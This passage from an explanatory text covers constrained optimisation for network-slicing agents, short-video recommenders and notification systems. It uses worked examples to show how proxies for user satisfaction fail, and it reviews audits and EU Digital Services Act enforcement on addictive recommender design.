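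SafeSlicing's formula also gives a quiet hour the same weight as a busy one, because it averages the day's 96 measurements over time. If an app had a delay of 0.9 s during the eight busiest hours and 0.45 s during the other sixteen, its daily average would be exactly 0.6 s. But if 80% of requests came in the busy hours, the average request would take 0.81 s.

The contract also has to specify whose delay counts. SafeSlice averages delay over all the users of a slice, and its game slice has only one to three players on average. If two players have a delay of 2 ms and a third has 20 ms, the average is 8 ms, so the agent meets a 10 ms limit even though the third player can hardly play. A limit on the worst-served user's delay would prevent this, but meeting it could take a lot of spectrum, because a phone with a weak signal needs far more to get the same speed.

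A measure of dissatisfaction may miss users who have given up on the service. In CLARA's simulation, dissatisfied users leave early, and fewer new ones arrive. Suppose 20 users each want 10 Mbit/s but share only 100 Mbit/s, so their dissatisfaction is 50%. If half of them leave, it drops to zero, although the network hasn't improved. Bad service can therefore make a constraint on the remaining users' dissatisfaction easier to meet. CLARA's reward doesn't prevent this either, since throughput is 100 Mbit/s before and after they leave.

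When demand exceeds capacity, no allocation satisfies every contract. The table shows three ways to share 100 Mbit/s among slices with a total demand of 200 Mbit/s.

| Rule | Calls (want 20) | Video (wants 60) | Games (want 120) | Slices served in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to demand | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal shares, with any surplus passed on | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Fixed priority: calls, video, games | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2 |

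Total throughput is the same in every row, so maximising it does not determine which rule the agent should use. That choice has to be based on the constraints or on a ranking that people have agreed on.

Liu, Ding and colleagues tested such a shortage. The slice for urgent files had only about two users, but its demand averaged about 295 Mbit/s, almost three times the total capacity. The video and call slices had around 50 users each, and their combined demand was about 7 Mbit/s. Sharing capacity in proportion to demand gave every slice about a third of what it needed, and according to the researchers all the users eventually left. CLARA gave the video and call slices more than they needed on average and the file slice about 23% of its demand, which kept many more users on the network.

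CLARA's choice seems sensible, but it followed from the simulator's assumptions about when users leave rather than from an agreement with users. If the urgent files had belonged to a hospital, the operator might have wanted the opposite. The drones' results show what can happen without a rule for shortages. Peng and colleagues trained their agents with five drones and five channels, then added more drones without further training. Successful broadcasts fell from 100% to 84% with six drones and 52% with ten, while the rate of data sent to the ground fell to 3.5 Mbit/s. The drones still kept their distance from each other because the simulation assumes a separate channel for the position data that the safety filter needs.

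Operators can avoid some shortages by refusing contracts they can't fulfil, which is the purpose of the feasibility check by Lisboa and colleagues. Refusal protects existing customers by turning new ones away. It doesn't help when a base station fails or a crowd gathers after the contracts are signed, so the operator still needs a rule for deciding whose service to reduce.

A slice can also meet its contract without satisfying its users, because the measurements are proxies for what people notice. CLARA's formula scores a slice with half the bandwidth it needs as half dissatisfied, but a phone call with half the data it needs may be unintelligible, while a video app can switch to a slightly blurrier picture. Similarly, a 200 ms pause goes unnoticed in a partly downloaded film but can ruin a virtual-reality game. SafeSlicing's measure is closer to the user's experience because it covers the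 whole wait for an answer, including the server's work, though it doesn't record whether the answer was right. To find out whether people are satisfied, an operator would have to survey them or look at what they do next.

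## A short-video recommender constrained by users' reactions

A short-video app records how long users watch each video and whether they like, share or comment on it, follow its author or click "not interested". The designers of the agent that picks the next video must decide which of these signals to maximise and which to constrain.

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), Cai, Xue and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, treat the choice of which video to show next as a constrained Markov decision process. A run starts when a user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. The state combines data on the candidate videos with what the platform knows about the user, such as their device, their location, the videos they have already been shown and their reactions to them. The action is the next video, and the reward is the time the user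 spends watching it.

In the live system, the agent outputs a list of numbers that represent the user's predicted interest in different topics. Each candidate video has a matching list. A ranking function multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and picks the video with the highest total to show the user.

The recommender's state leaves out a lot about the user. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that a recommender can't observe what users are thinking or whether they saw a recommendation, and that reactions can come long afterwards.

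An earlier version of the Kuaishou study, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), explains why watch time is the main goal. Every view produces it, and it measures attention, which platforms compete for. Users can share or comment on several platforms, so these reactions "could be sacrificed mildly". But people may also watch a video that annoys them, and reactions give the platform some evidence of whether they liked it. The 2023 study therefore sets a minimum for each secondary signal:

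$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_1^\pi(s)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^\pi(s)\big] \ge C_i, \qquad i = 2,\dots,m$$

$V_1$ and $V_i$ are the expected discounted totals of watch time and signal $i$, and $C_i$ is the minimum allowed value of $V_i$. For an unwelcome signal, such as "not interested" clicks, $C_i$ is a maximum. The constraints apply to cumulative totals averaged over all users.

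### Why watch time drowns out rarer reactions

KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video-sharing app, contains about 68 million video views. Every view has a watch time, but only one in 62 led to a like, one in 416 to a comment and one in 2,100 to a "hate" click, the dataset's strongest negative reaction.

A common method combines all the signals into one weighted score and trains one value model, a neural network that estimates the future total of that score. Suppose the score is the number of seconds watched plus 10 points for a comment, and watch time typically varies by 10 seconds from view to view. Doubling the comment rate from 0.24% to 0.48% raises the average score by only 0.024 points. Distinguishing this gain from chance variation in watch time would take about 700,000 views. Counting comments separately would reduce that to a few thousand.

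Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate value model for each signal. On one day of platform data, the separate models' predictions correlated better with actual outcomes, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. These gains are small, but the researchers consider 0.1% significant at their scale.

The weights are also hard to choose. Testing every combination of five weights for each of four secondary signals would take 625 training runs, and adjusting several multipliers during training makes it hard to keep stable.

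### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the researchers train one policy for each secondary signal, and each policy maximises only its own signal. They use an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses videos and another (the critic) is the value model. After each video, the method calculates the advantage, which is how much better the result was than the critic had predicted:

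$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the signal from this video and $s'$ is the next state. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely.

In the second stage, the researchers train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies $\pi_i$ from the first stage:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[A_1] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) \le \epsilon_i$$

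$D_{KL}$ measures how much two policies' probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. With one reference policy $\pi_2$ and a multiplier $\lambda$, the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_2(a|s)\; e^{A_1/\lambda}$$

With several reference policies, a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities replaces $\pi_2$.

Suppose the policy trained on likes would show video X with a probability of 80% and video Y with 20%, and Y's watch-time advantage is one unit higher than X's. The multiplier then determines how often the main policy shows Y:

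| Multiplier | Probability of showing Y |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

In practice, this constraint pulls the learned policy towards the reference policies without setting a fixed limit on its distance from them. Cai and colleagues give all the multipliers the same fixed value, so neither the minimums $C_i$ nor the distances $\epsilon_i$ affect training. A large enough gain in watch time can outweigh the pull, just as enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Even a strict limit on distance wouldn't guarantee a particular number of likes, because two policies can give actions similar probabilities and still differ in how many likes they get.

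A higher multiplier also doesn't always protect reactions better. In tests of values from 0.00001 to 0.1, watch time fell as the multiplier rose, but reactions were best at 0.0001 and worse at lower and higher values. The researchers explain that too large a multiplier interferes with learning.

### Results offline and on the platform

For the offline test, the researchers used KuaiRand's 150 most-viewed videos. They couldn't show new videos to the people in the dataset, so they gave more weight to recorded views of videos that the new policy would have been more likely to choose. The table shows changes relative to a policy that imitates the original recommendations.

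| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, one value model | +1.7% | +12.6% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Weighted score, separate value models | +1.1% | +11.0% | +5.8% | −8.5% |
| No main goal (Pareto method) | −7.4% | −4.9% | +5.2% | −57.0% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | +18.8% | +15.6% | −18.8% |

In the first row, watch time, likes and comments all rose, but "hate" clicks also rose by more than a quarter, which is why a platform might want a constraint. Separate value models removed that increase. The figures for "hate" clicks are the least certain because there are only two or three such clicks per 10,000 views.

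In the live test, the researchers trained the agents for a couple of days, then spent one day comparing them with the platform's usual ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only (maximises reactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

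The two-stage method had the highest watch time and kept about two thirds of the first stage's gain in shares. Kuaishou has since adopted it for all users. The researchers treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in reactions as statistically significant, so the fall in comments may be due to chance. They, however, attribute it to a natural trade-off with watch time.

If the fall in comments is real, it shows that pulling a policy toward a reference policy is different from setting a threshold. A rule that comments must not fall below their present level would have excluded this policy. Staying closer to the reference policy wouldn't have met the rule either, because comments fell slightly under that policy too. The live test combined shares, downloads and comments into one signal, so a gain in shares could offset a loss of comments. The published live results don't include negative reactions.

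### A cap on notifications

Notifications bring people back to an app, but too many can make them turn notifications off. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, show how the professional network LinkedIn can write this as a constrained problem. For each waiting notification $i$, the system decides whether to send it ($y_i = 1$) or not ($y_i = 0$):

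$$\max_y \sum_i \Delta F_i\, y_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i \le C_{\text{send}}, \qquad \sum_i P_i\, y_i \ge C_{\text{click}}$$

$\Delta F_i$ is how much sending the notification increases the user's chance of visiting within a set time, such as 24 hours. If a notification raises that chance from 90% to 92%, $\Delta F_i$ is only 0.02. $P_i$ is the chance that the user clicks on the notification. The first constraint caps the number of notifications sent, and the second requires a minimum number of expected clicks, so that the notifications are relevant.

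The solution is a single rule for all users. The system sends a notification if

$$\Delta F_i + \kappa_1 P_i > \kappa_2$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the multipliers of the two constraints. In the following invented example, the system may send two notifications and needs at least 0.25 expected clicks. Multipliers of 0.4 and 0.11 give the best choice.

| User | Added chance of a visit | Chance of a click | Score | Decision |
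|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0.108 | Don't send |
| B | 8% | 10% | 0.120 | Send |
| C | 6% | 15% | 0.120 | Send |
| D | 2% | 20% | 0.100 | Don't send |

Without the minimum for clicks, the system would choose A and B.

A platform could also require a minimum average number of added visits per notification. If the minimum is 0.05, sending all four notifications meets it because they average 0.065, even though D's adds only 0.02. The cap also applies to a total, so the system could still send one person a large share of the notifications.

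Yuan and colleagues tested a related rule for choosing when to send notifications that had already passed a relevance filter. Over a week, the rule increased visits by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.51% compared with sending them immediately. This result supports their estimates of added visits but doesn't test the cap.

LinkedIn later moved from constraints to a penalty. The agent in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) earns reward for visits and clicks and loses a fixed amount for each notification. It increased visits by 0.24% and sent 1.73% fewer notifications compared with a system whose sending threshold came from constrained optimisation. A version without a correction for overestimating the value of untested actions sent 7.72% more, so the penalty alone didn't determine how many notifications went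 out.

Facebook combined a penalty with a target for the total number of notifications. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, found that this total varied by 10–20% when the agent's policy ran by itself. They added a controller that regularly compares the total with the target, for example every ten minutes, and makes the agent send more or fewer notifications. The controller works like a multiplier that keeps adjusting after training.

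### A daily limit for each person

Twitter also limited each person's daily notifications, with a different limit for each of six types of user. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why a limit isn't enough by itself. Users can't open a notification they never receive, so an agent that maximises immediate opens sends one whenever the limit allows.

Their own agent also considers whether the user will open future notifications. It keeps track of how many notifications in a row the user has opened or ignored, because people who have ignored several are less likely to open the next. This pattern may have other causes, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how much of it the notifications cause. The table compares the agent with Twitter's existing filter in a 33-day test.

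| Rule | Daily limit | Sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send whenever allowed | Unchanged | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send whenever allowed | Raised by 2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Agent, 20% of the pattern is causal | Raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Agent, 40% of the pattern is causal | Unchanged | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

With the 20% assumption, the agent sent fewer notifications even though its limit was higher. The hard limit still protects against errors in the agent's model of users. The number of people who kept notifications on didn't change significantly in any group, but so few people change this setting that even a 33-day test may miss an effect.

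### Constraints in systems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems include explicit limits. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), which covers both generating and recommending videos, makes user feedback the main objective and sets thresholds for video quality and for how well a video matches the user's interests. In *CORAL* (2026), a large language model adjusts the settings of a live recommender and uses the observed effects in its next decision. The model can make changes only through tools that keep them within a resource budget, so this limit, which protects the platform's resources rather than its users, doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

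Many others use guardrails, which are measurements that must not get significantly worse in a live test. *NEXT* (2026) adds a model that processes both images and text to a short-video platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%, with no significant worsening in negative feedback. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0.72% increase in visits at LinkedIn with 1.68% fewer notifications and no significant change in the click rate, which was the guardrail. Such a check affects whether the company launches an agent, but it limits what the agent does afterwards only if the company keeps measuring and is ready to withdraw it.

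Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, has replaced its overall notification budget with an adjustable weight. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to send a notification and when to check again. The weight sets how heavily the agent counts the risk that someone turns notifications off against the chance of a visit, and staff can change it without retraining the agent. The only fixed limits are minimum gaps of some minutes after a notification or a visit.

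In a 14-day test, the new system increased the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and reduced the number of people who turned off notifications by 1.9%. One change to the agent's training also cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%, whereas a daily limit of 30 would have cut it to zero.

A recommender can improve many signals while harming a quantity that nobody has constrained. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that Kuaishou tested for a week on 5% of its traffic. Likes, follows, comments and other interactions increased, but views of new videos that had no audience yet fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version. Requiring a minimum number of such views would have protected new creators, though it might have reduced the other gains.

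### What an average can hide

These systems mostly constrain the average or total of reactions over all users. As with delay in a mobile network, an average can meet its limit while some people get much worse service. Suppose a platform requires at least 16 likes and at most 5 "not interested" clicks per 1,000 views. It introduces a policy that suits 90% of its users, and at first everyone watches the same number of videos.

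| | Likes before | Likes after | "Not interested" before | "Not interested" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 16 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Minority (10%) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Average | 16 | 16.6 | 4 | 4.7 |

Both limits are still met, although the minority now clicks "not interested" five times as often and likes a quarter as many videos. If these users then watch half as many videos, the average falls to 3.9 "not interested" clicks, which is lower than before the change. Measured dissatisfaction in the mobile network fell in the same way when users left.

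Results also differed between groups of users in the Twitter test. O'Brien and colleagues found that their agent improved the balance between notifications sent and opened for most of the six user types, but did less well for two of them when the daily limit was higher. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) warns that a strategy that engages frequent users may drive occasional ones away. It recommends measuring effects separately for each group and treating limits on complaints and opt-outs as hard constraints.

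A platform can add a constraint for a particular group of users after finding a problem that affects them. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes an Instagram system that chooses how to respond to suspected abuse. When the system appeared to be too harsh on people using Instagram in a mobile browser, the team added a constraint on how much it could reduce their activity.

The platform can enforce such limits only if it knows which group to measure and has enough data on it. At KuaiRand's rate, a million views produce about 480 "hate" clicks. If a test compares two sets of a million views each from a small group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10%, so the platform could miss a real increase of that size.

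## Measuring user satisfaction with surveys and audits, and regulating for it

A video platform that sets a minimum for likes and a maximum for "not interested" clicks is constraining proxies for user satisfaction. To check these proxies, the platform must first define satisfaction and then measure it another way for comparison.

Suppose someone watches short videos in bed until 2 a.m. and enjoys nearly every one, but says the next morning that they would rather have slept. After three months of such nights, they are tired and in low spirits. Each night would satisfy a constraint on pleasure in the moment but violate one on approval after reflection. The nights would also violate a constraint on wellbeing, but that would show up only after the three months.

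| Meaning of satisfaction | Possible proxy | Available after | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure now | Watching to the end, a like | Seconds | People also finish videos that make them angry |
| Approval on reflection | A survey answer | Minutes or days | People may praise documentaries they never finish |
| Wellbeing over months | Questions about mood and sleep | Months | Mood also depends on work, health and family |

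Wellbeing is the hardest of these to use in training. A person who watches 100 videos a day has seen about 9,000 after three months, and one score at the end can't show which videos did good or harm. Comparing two versions of a recommender is easier but slow. A platform would have to follow about 1,600 people per version for the full three months to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary).

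### Why proxies fail under optimisation

A proxy can work well until an agent starts to maximise it. Suppose viewers watch a dull clip for 30 seconds, an ordinary one for two minutes and a good documentary for six, and their later ratings rise in the same order. Watch time then looks like a reliable proxy for satisfaction. But a few clips hold viewers for nine minutes by promising an ending that never comes, and viewers rate these lowest. They are so rare that they hardly affect the overall correlation between watch time and ratings. An agent that maximises watch time will seek them out and recommend them, and creators who notice will make more. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

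YouTube has changed its main proxy more than once for this reason. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, described the changes on the company's blog in September 2021. The recommender at first relied on clicks, but people also click on misleading titles and then leave. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later added surveys, because people don't value all the time they spend watching.

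Newer proxies are based on what people do next, which is meant to bring them closer to users' judgment on reflection. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for searching short videos, trains on a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 that combines whether users rewrite their search with whether they come back. A rewritten search scores zero because it suggests that the results didn't help. But someone who got a good answer may also rewrite the search to learn more, and users who have given up won't rewrite it at all. An agent could also raise the rewriting part of the score by discouraging further searches, which is presumably one reason to include whether users come back.

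### Asking a few viewers and predicting the other answers

YouTube's surveys ask some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. According to Goodrow, the company counts the time spent watching as "valued watch time" only if the rating is four or five. Most people never answer a survey about most videos, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has to predict the missing ratings. It keeps some answers out of the training data to test the predictions.

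A platform can then use the predictions to rank videos. One simple way is to multiply the expected viewing time by the predicted chance of a high rating:

$$\text{expected valued minutes} = \text{expected minutes} \times P(\text{rating} \ge 4)$$

A video that people watch for ten minutes, with a 40% chance of a high rating, scores 4 (10 × 0.4). One that they watch for six minutes, with an 80% chance, scores 4.8 and ranks higher. But one that they watch for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance, scores 6 and ranks above both, so enough watch time can still outweigh dissatisfaction, as it can when dissatisfaction is only penalized. A constraint would require, for example, that the predicted chance of a high rating average at least 60% over everything the agent shows.

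YouTube's ranking has since moved closer to constrained optimisation. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns predictions of users' short-term behaviour into a list of recommendations meant to maximise long-term satisfaction. Its constrained optimisation algorithm keeps the trade-offs between several goals stable. The researchers tested the system in live experiments, and YouTube adopted it.

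Predicted satisfaction can also be wrong, and one reason is that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers may answer surveys at different rates. Suppose 70,000 of 100,000 viewers are satisfied, and 1% of them answer a survey, while 3% of the 30,000 dissatisfied viewers do. The platform receives 700 satisfied and 900 dissatisfied answers and concludes that only 44% of viewers are satisfied. If satisfied viewers are more likely to answer, the platform overestimates satisfaction, and a constraint can appear to hold when it doesn't.

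*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews methods for handling this problem and the extreme scarcity of answers. Some fill in missing answers from viewers' behaviour. Another, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the probability that such a person would respond. In the example, each satisfied answer would count for 100 people and each dissatisfied one for about 33, which restores the true 70%. But the platform has to estimate these probabilities from its data about users, such as their age or how often they visit. If two people look the same in that data and the unhappy one is more likely to answer, the weights can't correct the difference. A survey inside the app also can't reach people who have stopped using it.

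The kind of satisfaction a survey measures depends on how the question is worded. "Did you enjoy this?" measures pleasure, "Was this worth your time?" measures a considered judgment, and "Do you want more like this?" measures what the viewer wants recommended in future. After a report on a famine, a viewer might answer no, yes and no. Viewers can also answer differently as soon as the video ends than they would the next morning.

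The most serious error comes from predicting answers for videos and viewers unlike those in the survey. Suppose an agent can choose from 1,000 videos, of which 900 would satisfy the viewer and 100 would hold the viewer's attention for longer but leave them dissatisfied. A model that is wrong about 5% of each group approves 855 of the good videos and five of the bad ones, so only 0.6% of the approved videos are bad. But if the agent then shows the five approved videos with the longest expected watch time, all five are bad, even if the agent has no information about the model's mistakes.

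Testing the model on held-back answers wouldn't reveal this unless the test focused on the videos the agent prefers. A platform can check for it by surveying viewers about a random sample of the videos the agent shows and never training the agent on those answers. Small groups are again the hardest to check. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error for the share of satisfied viewers is about one percentage point overall, but about ten points for a group that makes up 1% of the sample.

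### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Outside researchers can also compare what a platform shows with what its users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Economists call preferences inferred from such behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report when asked "stated preferences".

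The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see such tweets on Twitter. For tweets they considered political, they also answered questions about the tweet's leaning and its effect on their view of each side.

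The table shows how the algorithm's feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or own side | – | +0.24 |
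| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back. Using GPT-4, a language model, to rate the content of the same tweets led to similar conclusions.

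The last row of the table matters most for a satisfaction constraint. If Twitter had required that users want the algorithm's tweets at least as much as the chronological ones, its algorithm would have met this condition when averaged over all tweets, even though it did clearly worse on political tweets. Measuring time spent would not have revealed this problem either, because Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

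Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the algorithm's feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Participants' opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility towards opponents fell sharply, and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

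This part of the study was exploratory, with only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. The algorithm had picked roughly half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The ratings also describe reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes.

Whether ranking has lasting effects is disputed. In November 2025 *Science* published an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, who used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Showing volunteers fewer of these posts warmed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them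 more cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The result supports the claim that the order of a feed influences attitudes, but the experiment didn't test ranking by stated preferences, because the researchers chose the criterion themselves.

By contrast, an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the platforms' algorithms on political hostility between two weeks and three months after the start, according to Milli and colleagues. The two results are compatible if only some posts affect hostility. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole algorithm with a chronological feed, which changed many things at once, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the exposure to hostile posts.

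A study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues also contradicts the finding that stated preferences favour one's own group. They found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, but their own race or religion more by reflex. If so, the effect of a stated-preference constraint depends on what the posts are about.

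### What the Digital Services Act requires

A platform can choose its own measure of satisfaction, or none, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties that concern users' wellbeing. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

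Article 28 of the DSA separately requires all but the smallest platforms that children can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty. They include adapting recommenders so that minors see less harmful content.

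In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against two companies, TikTok and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook:

| Date | Platform | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Instagram and Facebook | Age checks for children under 13 |
| July | TikTok | Protections on minors' accounts |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos |

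The February case concerns infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

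The July findings against Meta are similar. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission asks for changes that include a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Meta's platforms was still open then.

The November case examines in the most detail how a recommender works. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes an algorithm that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose legal videos that broke none of TikTok's rules. They also found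 that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences" and stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In effect, it is asking the company to put stated preferences ahead of revealed ones. TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it already gives users direct control over what they see.

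The companies can contest all of these findings before the Commission makes a final decision. If it decides against them, it can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The case against X led to the first fine under these provisions, about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, the February case against TikTok would end in July 2027 and the November case in April 2028, not counting any appeals.

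### What the law leaves an engineer to decide

A network's service contract at least states a number of milliseconds. The DSA contains no such figure for wellbeing, and the Commission's press releases don't supply one. Suppose an engineer at TikTok tries to turn the February findings into a constraint on use by minors at night:

$$\text{minutes of use by minors at night} \le d$$

Besides choosing $d$, the engineer has to decide when night begins, whether the limit applies to each child or to an average across children, and whether it covers one night or a month. An average could again hide a few children who watch for hours. The app also has to estimate who is a minor, and each error either restricts an adult or leaves a child unprotected.

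Rabbit holes are harder to define because the harm is cumulative. Officials gave the example of videos about "what I eat in a day", which can be harmless individually but damaging in a long series. A filter that checks one video at a time would approve them all. The engineer could instead cap the share of recent videos on a sensitive topic. A cap of 20% in any 50 consecutive videos would allow ten, so someone who watches 500 videos in a day could still see 100 about weight loss without a breach. A Commission official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos, but that description doesn't establish how many it takes to cause harm.

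Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), note that the DSA doesn't define wellbeing and that scholars disagree about it. Some theories judge it by how people feel, others by whether they get what they prefer, and others by their living conditions or what they are able to do. Baranowska and Malgieri propose a formula for regulators that combines "attention abuse", measured by time spent and exposure to content, with harm to a person's autonomy, health or social participation. The formula specifies which quantities an engineer should record, but not how to weigh an hour of use against a loss of autonomy, or how much of either is too much.

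Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission could lose in court because the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scrolling. A public authority may impose a penalty only under a rule clear enough for the accused to foresee what it required. Article 35 allows the Commission to publish guidelines on particular risks, as it did for minors under Article 28, but it hasn't done so for addictive design. Morgan considers the harm real and regulation overdue, and wants the Commission to write the guidelines before it enforces the duty.

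The argument for an open-ended duty is that platforms change faster than laws, and companies may optimise against a published threshold. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adjust to them. But a company can't program its system to respect a limit it doesn't know. The Commission could reduce this conflict by publishing the limits and keeping only the test accounts and the sampling secret.

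The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, of 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. Children aged 13 to 15 could use "mini accounts" that their parents create, which platforms would have to limit to an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal.

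An engineer could write the hour-a-day limit as a cumulative constraint for each child, with a known threshold and period. This would cap how much time an agent can take from a child's sleep, but it wouldn't affect what the child watches in that hour. An agent that maximises watch time would try to fill the whole hour, just as Twitter's notification agent used up its daily allowance when it maximised immediate opens.

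The proposal would also forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. This rule is much less exact, because a recommender that gives 99% of the weight to watch time and 1% to survey answers doesn't rely solely on engagement.

### Should stated preferences outrank behaviour?

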